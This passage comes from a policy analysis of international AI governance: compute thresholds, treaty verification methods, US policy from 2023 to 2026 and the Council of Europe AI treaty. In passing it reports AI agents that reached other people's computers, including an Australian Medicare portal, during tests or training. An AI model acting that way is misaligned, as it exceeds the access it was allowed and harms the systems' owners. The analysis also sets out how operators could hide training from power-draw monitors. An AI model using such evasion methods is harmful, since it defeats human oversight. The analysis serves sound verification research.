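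More recent designs vary widely in ambition. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson for an agency convened by the United Nations. The United States and China would start negotiating immediately and have a first version running by 2028. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) looks for equivalents of the IAEA's powers within research institutions. Audits of software repositories would replace inspections, and funding agencies could penalise violations through their grants. This could begin without a treaty, but it would have little power over companies that do not need public grants. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) discusses a secure data centre that two rival states would oversee jointly, so that each could check the other's AI work without seeing its secrets.

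### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

Several designs use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which the rules apply. Compute is convenient to regulate because a developer must assemble the chips before training a model. However, the number of chips needed can change quickly.

Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs:

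10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 29,000 chips:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives a similar figure, a tenfold fall in compute costs every two years. After two years, the same result would take a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and about 3,200 chips. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover it. After a little over four years, it would take less than 10²⁴ operations, which about 290 chips could perform in 100 days. The equivalent for the IAEA would be a fall in its significant quantity of plutonium from 8 kg to less than 1 kg in two years.

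A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as leading developers keep using more compute. One that once covered only the most advanced models will eventually cover many ordinary ones. An agency could end up inspecting more models every year while missing efficient and dangerous ones just below the threshold.

The agency could lower the threshold each year, but then it would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually exceed the threshold, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. An annual adjustment might also come too late. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a similar advance, work that had required 29,000 chips could suddenly be done with about 4,000.

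MIRI's draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, and it would not work for long without this restriction. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of algorithmic progress, they could get the same result in about 200 days. Even without that progress, they could pass 10²² operations, the threshold above which a training run needs approval, in about 18 days. Because these small clusters would be unmonitored, the approval rule would depend largely on their owners' honesty.

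*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and lets the meaning of "high-end" change as chips improve. This keeps inspectors out of small laboratories and people's homes, but they could miss a small project with very efficient algorithms. The narrower scope gives less protection, but it seems more realistic for an agreement that needs American political support.

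### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues adapt their inspection framework from the IAEA's. A government or company declares what its chips are doing, and inspectors check that the declaration is true. As the IAEA learned in Iraq, inspectors also have to check that it is complete, by looking for undeclared work in known data centres and for undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a country can hide another one.

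A register of chips is the natural first step. Trager and colleagues suggested exploring one that would give each chip a unique identity number and record its owner. Registering new chips should be fairly easy, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the advanced ones, according to O'Keefe.

Older chips are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. If those million chips were all as powerful as an H100, they could perform about 35 training runs of the size in the example at once. They almost certainly belong to many owners, so the largest hidden cluster is probably far smaller. But Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China suggests that several hundred thousand can end up in one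 country despite American export controls.

Inspectors could not tell from a register of owners where the chips are or what they are being used for. Large data centres are easy to spot, partly because they need so much electricity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The 3,200 chips that could do the same job two years later would need only about 4.5 megawatts, as much as many factories use.

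Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but that inspectors could not be certain that none existed. They would have a better chance if the country cooperated, because a rival can study satellite images on its own but needs permission to fly over the country and help from electricity companies to examine their records.

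The IAEA makes routine visits to nuclear sites and, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, can start a special inspection when it lacks the information to do its job. An AI agency would probably need both powers. On site, its staff could count the chips, compare them with the register and install monitoring equipment, but they could not tell by looking whether a chip was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

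Timing is also a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for nuclear inspectors, because diverted plutonium still exists a month later, while a finished training run may leave behind only a file. Occasional visits could therefore miss an entire run. MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least until better technology made this unnecessary.

### Checking what the chips are doing

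Electricity use is the most accessible sign of AI training, since data centres already measure it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a building's total use cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Data on network traffic and chip activity help. Software that uses them has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but that result is weak evidence of how well it would work if a data centre's owner tried to deceive it.

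Researchers have since shown that a single chip's power use reveals much more about the work being done than a building's electricity bill does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current sensor to an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their method separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been developed on. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the model's weights, because this step leaves a distinctive pattern in the power readings.

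A government that wanted to cheat would try to disguise that pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings, using four methods to make training look like inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) added recordings of training hidden inside workloads the operator had declared as ordinary service to users. These experiments address the right problem, but they used only one model of chip, and a data centre with 29,000 chips and a hostile owner would be a much harder test.

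Power readings have a more basic weakness, because the same amount of electricity can support different amounts of computation. A cheat could declare an inefficient job, run it efficiently and use the saved power for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much computation this could hide on Nvidia A100 chips. One deceptive schedule matched the expected energy use while hiding computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity, so they set no useful limit. That figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could rerun the declared work for comparison and the cheat faced the tightest restrictions.

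These percentages matter more as algorithms improve. If they applied to the whole 29,000-chip data centre, the owner could hide the work of almost 12,000 chips at 41%, which two years later would be more than enough for the 3,200-chip training run. At 5.9%, the owner could hide the work of only about 1,700 chips, and the same run would take about six months instead of 100 days. Better checks might therefore only slow a cheat down, but the extra months would give other evidence time to emerge. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem at large plutonium plants.

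Baker and colleagues describe stronger methods. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through them, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a training run on computers they trust and see whether the results match. Security features inside the chips could keep records that the owner could not alter. Some versions of these features are already common, but much of the rest exists only as a design. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

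Some of these tools could enforce rules as well as check compliance. A chip that blocks forbidden work, for example, would give great power to whoever controlled the setting. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Even so, foreign customers might hesitate to buy American chips with this feature, and Nvidia would have good reason to lobby against it.

Advanced AI could also attack the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI systems. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this is a near-term concern.

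### What people can reveal

Until the technical methods improve, the most practical checks involve people. A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because the programmes need no complex technology. They also recommend staff interviews and intelligence gathering by national agencies. They are unsure how well these checks would work. A small group of loyal employees could keep a secret, and an authoritarian state could threaten anyone who talked. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

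*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Similar sources might reveal a hidden data centre that satellites had missed. But a government cannot easily share intelligence with other countries without exposing how it got it, so this evidence may persuade allies more than rivals.

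Checking a ban on research would depend even more on people, because a new algorithm may need few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, which would make interviews feasible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban and ranks them informally by their likely benefits and by drawbacks such as the loss of privacy. Some would look for covert projects, and others would monitor organisations or chips that a state had declared. Interviewers might learn what a laboratory was working on, but a duty to answer questions about unpublished ideas would probably face free-speech challenges in American courts.

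### Objections to AI inspection

Inspection could expose the secrets of the companies and states that agree to it. Harack argues that a computer program can do much of the inspecting. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, tried this with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could read the program in advance, and the program then processed private data from more than one party without revealing it to the others. The method relies on confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip is using it. Inspectors may also have secrets to protect, because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

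Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use this method at scale today, but does not trust it to resist a serious attack by the United States or China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more secure arrangement. While a model trains, the owner's hardware would produce digital fingerprints that identify the data without revealing them. The owner would later bring the data to a neutral data centre under joint supervision. A program there would check the data against the fingerprints, so that the owner could not substitute more innocent data. It would then run the agreed tests and release only the results. Harack expects a robust system to need a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

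Even perfect cryptography would not hide the location of a data centre. Inspections would reveal where the important sites were, and so where to attack. This was also one of the problems with the Baruch Plan. The risk matters less for commercial AI, since rivals can already see the largest buildings from space, but it still gives governments a strong reason to keep inspectors away from military sites.

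Civilian and military AI also use the same chips. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence systems out of their proposal, hoping that experience with civilian rules will later help with arms control. IAEA inspections in the United States have a similar exemption. The gap would be more serious for AI, because a government could move a forbidden training run from a company's data centre to an exempt one with identical equipment. A register could at least record how many chips went to exempt sites, and a treaty could cap that number. Washington might accept such a cap if China did too, but each would have to trust that the other had declared all its chips.

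Copied models are harder to deal with because stolen weights, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied any number of times. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. O'Keefe's plan would require developers to protect their weights from theft, and Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep weights encrypted so that only other approved chips could read them. Serving a model to millions of users still takes many chips, which inspectors might find, but Baker and colleagues are not sure that a frontier model needs to run at that scale to be dangerous. None of these measures covers models whose weights are already public.

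The hardest objection to answer is that AI has no agreed equivalent of diverted plutonium. Compute measures how much work went into a model, but not what the model can do. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, which is why they set their limit so low. Baker and colleagues make the same point about verification. Inspectors might prove that a model stayed below a compute limit or a score on a safety test, but not that the limit was set at the right level.

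A treaty could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to run agreed tests before releasing a powerful model, for example to see whether it made weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Inspectors could then check that the developer had tested the same model it released and reported the results honestly. This would demand much less of American companies than MIRI's ban. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous result, and update the tests as models improved.

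## US policy on global AI rules from 2023 to 2026

No international agency could inspect American data centres without the US government's consent. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the UN General Assembly in adopting its first resolution on AI. In November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The two positions differ less than they appear to, because the resolution created no legal duties and the Biden administration rarely proposed any.

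### From the UN resolution to "globalist regulation"

The Biden administration began with voluntary safety commitments, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made at the White House in July 2023. An executive order that October required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it applied only within the United States. Abroad, the administration sought shared principles, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed on in the same month.

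The General Assembly resolution of 21 March 2024 had the widest support of these efforts. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that helps sustainable development, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024) counts 123 co-sponsors, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China among them. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so governments with doubts could stay silent. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, said that the members had chosen to govern AI "rather than let it govern us", but called the resolution just a first step.

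The United States seems to have wanted other countries to discuss AI in terms it had helped to choose. It achieved this with Chinese support and gave up almost none of its freedom of action. The resolution was not binding and did not require any member to change a law or open a laboratory.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That July his government published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats AI as a contest between countries. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" (reproduced in *Noteworthy*, 2025, an annotated version by researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank). One of the plan's three parts, on diplomacy, aims to sell American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

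At that point the administration did not plan to leave those bodies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes its complaint that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. But the law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, reads the plan as a call for active participation, since China might otherwise fill the gap. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed that aim but objected that the plan treats partner countries mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

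The US tone hardened two months later, on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. At the same meeting, ministers from Panama and Sierra Leone called for a global framework.

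The UN's plans were milder than the American speech implied. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would only provide places to cooperate, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN launched the next day, is a yearly discussion with no authority.

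Kratsios used broader language in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), before warning again about "bureaucracies and centralized control". Taken literally, that rejection would cover even a scientific panel. He partly softened his position when he returned to the Security Council that September. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that he supported international dialogue on new technologies but rejected "a globalist scheme of control". He also warned that such dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to A News.

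Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, though he called AI "SI", for super intelligence. On 29 September he had ordered federal agencies to adopt that name, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. Taken together, his government's statements rule out binding global rules and any body that could impose them, but leave room for talks, industry standards and agreements with individual countries.

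### The administration's case for national rules

In 2026, Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' representatives would regulate AI on Americans' behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people. His point was that Americans can vote against the legislators who pass an AI law they dislike, but nobody elects the board of an international agency, and some of its members would represent unelected governments.

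The objection is stronger for a more powerful agency. An agency with the powers in MIRI's draft treaty could stop large training runs anywhere in the world and interview researchers about their work. If a few governments captured it, they would control advanced AI, and other countries could not easily develop their own. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that rules made in the name of safety could end in "tyrannical control". A weaker agency would avoid this danger but would be less able to prevent harm from AI.

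Global rules would also be slow to correct. For example, better algorithms would soon make a compute threshold written into a treaty out of date, and changing it might require every member's consent. Kratsios prefers rules for particular uses and sectors, which a country can adapt as the technology changes. He adds that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

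He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said fear had kept the world from fully using for decades. The comparison fits poorly with an argument against international agencies, because the IAEA has promoted nuclear power since 1957, and high reactor costs and national rules did more to hold the industry back.

Trump's main objection to AI regulation is competition with China. The Indian Express article *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS's *60 Minutes* shortly before the Shenzhen summit that he did not want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position". The strongest version of this concern is about compliance. If an American company broke an AI treaty, employees, journalists and courts could help expose it. China has fewer of these checks, so the same treaty could restrain the United States more than China unless inspectors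 had very good methods for detecting violations.

Today's inspection methods are not good enough to dismiss that worry. But the worry counts against unverified agreements, and it does not favour the national rules that Kratsios recommends. An American law slows only companies under American jurisdiction. A government that feared losing its lead might prefer a verifiable treaty to a strict domestic law, because the treaty would apply to China too.

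Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. This is wrong, because China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, although they cover what the services show users more than how capable a model may become.

The administration's case is weakest on harm that crosses borders. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help. Australia has already had a smaller version of this problem. Its government's freedom to regulate on behalf of Australians did not make it aware that an American company's agent had entered its Medicare portal. At the Shenzhen meeting, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation'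 of AI in any form*).

The United States also applies the principle of sovereignty unevenly. Kratsios tells other countries to regulate AI as their own people want, yet American officials pressed the G20 countries in September 2026 to avoid new AI rules and have warned the European Union against regulating further. Concern for sovereignty alone would not explain this pressure, which is consistent with wanting to sell American AI abroad.

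### Military freedom and company interests

Officials rarely cite the freedom to use AI militarily as a reason for rejecting global rules, but it is probably one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told officers at the National Defense University in October 2024 that the United States had to adopt AI for military and intelligence use faster than its rivals. He thought those rivals were unlikely to accept the same principles. The restrictions his government accepted were ones it could change itself, such as a risk framework for American security agencies.

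However, a government that wanted only to protect its armed forces could ask for an exemption, as the United States did in its inspection agreement with the IAEA. The civilian body that Trager and colleagues propose already excludes military AI. Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, which contains his broadest rejection of global governance, does not mention the armed forces. Limits on commercial AI would still affect the military indirectly. Sullivan wanted the security agencies to use the newest commercial systems soon after companies developed them, so a limit on what companies may train would also limit what the Pentagon can buy.

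Company interests are a better explanation of US policy, though a partial one. According to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), American goals largely match those of the biggest AI companies, which want less regulation or a role in writing it. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Foreign rules therefore affect most of the industry's users. He spent much of his speech promoting a programme to export American AI, with government loans to help poorer countries buy it.

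AI companies disagree with one another about rules. At the G20 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked governments to set up safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for more international cooperation than the administration wants. They may risk little by asking for rules they do not expect to get, but the administration cannot simply be repeating the companies' wishes.

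The Trump administration may be listening to other parts of the industry. In October 2026, Trump's advisers on AI included David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A chip company earns more when everyone builds faster, so it has less to gain from common limits than a developer that worries about less careful rivals.

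### The Senate's record on treaties

A binding AI treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The Senate has refused to approve some well-known treaties, but it has also approved several that let foreign inspectors into the United States.

| Treaty | What the Senate did | Could outsiders inspect American sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, with the Soviet Union | Approved it 93–5 in 1988 | Yes, missile sites |
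| Chemical Weapons Convention | Approved it 74–26 in 1997 | Yes, including private chemical plants |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Rejected it 48–51 in 1999 | Yes, if members suspected a test |
| New START, with Russia | Approved it 71–26 in 2010 | Yes, bases for long-range nuclear weapons |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Has never held a final vote | No, but an international authority would oversee deep-sea mining |

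The test ban fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed in the Senate. Its opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons. For at least the next 25 years, the United States still kept to the voluntary halt to testing it had begun in 1992. The Senate accepted this policy but refused to make it a permanent legal duty.

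The Law of the Sea treaty is better evidence that sovereignty matters in its own right. President Reagan refused to sign it in 1982, mainly because of its rules on mining the deep seabed. Negotiators changed those rules in 1994, and presidents of both parties later supported the treaty, as did the leaders of the armed forces and the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby. Despite this support, 34 Republican senators said in 2012 that they would vote against it, which was enough to stop it. Many of them objected to giving an international body authority over American activity at sea.

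The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how an AI treaty might pass. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and had started doing so, and the treaty required other members to do the same. The American chemical industry lobbied for it, partly because companies in countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. Even so, the US law implementing the treaty let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

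An AI treaty would currently resemble the nuclear test ban treaty more than the chemical weapons treaty, because it would limit a technology in which the United States leads, and senators could reasonably doubt that inspectors would detect cheating. Better verification and support from AI companies would make it more like the chemical weapons treaty. The arms control treaties with Moscow suggest that senators will also accept intrusive inspections when a named rival has to accept the same ones.

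The Senate's record helps explain why presidents seldom propose binding rules, but it does not explain opposition to a UN dialogue or a scientific panel, since neither requires the Senate's consent.

### What Biden's policy already showed

In an October 2024 speech, Sullivan listed the Biden administration's international achievements on AI: a code of conduct, two sets of summit principles, a political declaration on military AI and the General Assembly resolution. None of these creates a legal duty. The main exception is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the United States signed in September 2024. Biden's administration was more open to cooperation than Trump's, but it never proposed an international inspectorate or asked the Senate to approve an AI treaty.

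Both presidents also wanted to stay ahead of China. Biden's government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Sullivan warned that the American lead was "not guaranteed". He welcomed talks with China about AI risks but did not offer to slow down. A future Democratic president might well return to the UN's discussions but be no more willing to accept foreign inspectors.

Biden's government used the UN to spread AI principles it liked, whereas Trump treats international discussions of AI rules as a danger in themselves. Nextgov notes that he has ordered officials to withdraw from several international bodies and cut funding for others, so his position on AI is part of a wider policy. His government also tries to discourage AI rules in other countries.

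The two administrations also disagree about safety. Sullivan argued that safety standards speed up the adoption of a technology, citing early railways, where common standards let trains run faster. Kratsios treats a focus on safety as slowing adoption. But he said in New Delhi that a lack of trust was one of the two main obstacles to the use of AI in the United States, and that rules protecting the public were necessary to overcome it. The two men therefore differ less on domestic regulation than their speeches on global governance suggest.

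### Signs of flexibility

Trump's government has made several offers that do not fit its general position. The first came in September 2025, when Trump pledged to promote a "trusted AI verification system" for the international ban on biological weapons, according to a summary of an NBC report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The treaty that established the ban has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Trump's system would have been a notable change of course, but there is little public evidence that anyone has built it.

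Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, said in 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. He added that it had not yet decided how to proceed. The clearest result so far came in September, when Trump and President Xi of China agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Among allies, the United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition that deals mainly with supply chains.

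In the same week as Helberg's remarks, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine new models for security risks before release. Participation was voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also relies on companies' goodwill. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

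Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It closely resembles the commitments that Biden obtained in 2023, and a company under pressure from a competitor can stop complying with either. The outside auditor could still be useful, because an international body could save a great deal of work by relying on good audits if the companies let it see the results.

A few days later Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and what part the government should play in overseeing it. They will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton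 As AI Czar* (2026). The United States would need a domestic system for reporting such incidents before it could reliably warn other countries about them.

The task force is also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A few days later in Athens, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the task force would consider possible regulation and that Washington intended to work closely with allies, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). He did not say what form this cooperation would take.

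Trump's remarks are the least reliable of these signs. In the *60 Minutes* interview he said "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work on them with Democrats. But he had already said in September that he was not against some guardrails, as Duster reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). A day after that report, Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, described him rejecting calls for safety regulation for the third time in three days. In September and in the interview, he was talking about American rules. His speech in Shenzhen, soon after the interview, did not suggest that he would accept international ones.

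### Pressure at home

Some of the calls for regulation that Trump rejected in September 2026 came from the AI industry. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" that could be helping China.

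Altman and Amodei told the Security Council on 23 September that no single actor should dominate AI, and urged countries to manage its risks together. Later in the same meeting, Kratsios told the Council that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. In the 1950s the White House had to persuade a doubtful Senate to accept an international agency. This time the White House was resisting calls for more international cooperation from the heads of two leading American companies.

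Some AI company leaders support international cooperation, but with limits. Amodei supports it only if democracies keep their lead over China, a condition close to Trump's own concern. Leading companies might also benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But given these leaders' support, the administration cannot credibly argue that the whole industry regards international cooperation as a threat.

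Most registered voters also want more AI regulation. In an October survey, 66% favoured it, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November midterms, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and anger about data centres often has more to do with electricity bills than with dangerous models. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI decided few votes outside local contests. Voters who want Congress to regulate OpenAI also may not want the UN to do so.

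Democrats won both the House and the Senate in those elections. Some of their plans would give the United States things that it now lacks:

- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible for technology, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and compulsory incident reports.
- House Democrats who lead committees have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.
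- The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would regulate the most advanced models.
- Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, supports an independent technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

Predictions about these plans differ. Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027. He points out that a political fund backed by the AI industry lost the only competitive race it entered, while funds that support AI safety did well. He also thinks Trump might sign such a law after a defeat that heavy. The National Law Review expects hearings and narrower measures, and considers gridlock a real possibility.

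The cautious forecast looks more likely, given the votes required. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four to six Republicans, which looks possible. Overriding a veto would be much harder because it takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if everyone votes. Hashim's highest figure for the Democrats, from the day after the election, was 261 seats. Trump reminded Congress of his veto that same day, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). A strong law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes to override him, unless Congress attaches it to a defence or spending bill that he needs.

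Congress has even less influence over diplomacy. It can hold hearings and provide money, but it cannot make a president negotiate a treaty. It could, however, create a national regulator with the power to test models and demand reports. The United States would need one to join a system like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, which relies on national regulators. A law that created one for domestic reasons would meet that requirement before any treaty talks began.

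## The Council of Europe treaty and the AI summit declarations

The United States has signed one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments have also issued political declarations at a series of AI summits since 2023. If the United States objects to such an agreement, negotiators may weaken the text, or the United States may refuse to sign it, or sign it and never ratify it. But other governments had objections too, and some of the exemptions that suit the United States would probably exist without its objections.

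### What the treaty requires

The treaty took two years to negotiate. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the talks included the Council's 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States. As a non-member, the United States could not vote on the final text, so its influence came from how much the other negotiators wanted it to sign.

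The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) applies human rights law to AI. It requires governments to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine courts, elections and other democratic institutions. When an AI system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and to complain to an authority. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether to ban some uses.

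Many of these duties require little new law. The treaty usually asks governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that existing laws, or even administrative guidance, may be enough. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, and DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024) notes that it lacks specific sanctions such as fines. Each government that joins must report on its progress within two years and periodically after that.

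The treaty includes a weak version of incident warning. Members must share useful information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research or private companies, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline. Australia, which learned of the Medicare access a month late, took part in the negotiations but has not signed.

Another clause excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training an advanced model would therefore usually fall outside the treaty until the model is released. The agent incidents of 2026 are harder to classify, because the agents reached other people's computers during tests or training. A government could argue either way about whether the treaty applied, depending on whether it wanted to investigate.

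### How the rules for companies changed

Private companies build most advanced AI, so a treaty that covered only governments would leave much of the problem unaddressed. In December 2023, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three competing options for how the treaty would treat companies. The final text is a compromise between them.

| Version | Public bodies | Private companies |
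|---|---|---|
| Draft, option A | The treaty applies | The treaty applies in the same way |
| Draft, option B | The treaty applies | Governments take "appropriate steps" |
| Draft, option C | Governments take all appropriate measures, including laws | The treaty applies, but governments "address progressively" the risks |
| Final text | Governments "shall apply" the treaty | Governments "shall address" the risks, by applying the treaty's main duties or by "other appropriate measures" |

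The final wording keeps option B's division between public bodies and companies. It also uses option C's language about addressing risks, but omits the word "progressively", which would have made delay easier to defend. Each government must declare which of the two methods it will use for companies. The negotiators settled this quickly. The version sent to PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, in March 2024 already contained the compromise.

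The December draft does not identify which countries wanted which option. According to press reports during the talks, the United States led an effort to limit the treaty to public bodies, with support from Britain, Canada and others, while the European Commission resisted. The compromise is consistent with those reports, but the talks were private, and the reports are weaker evidence than a record of each country's position.

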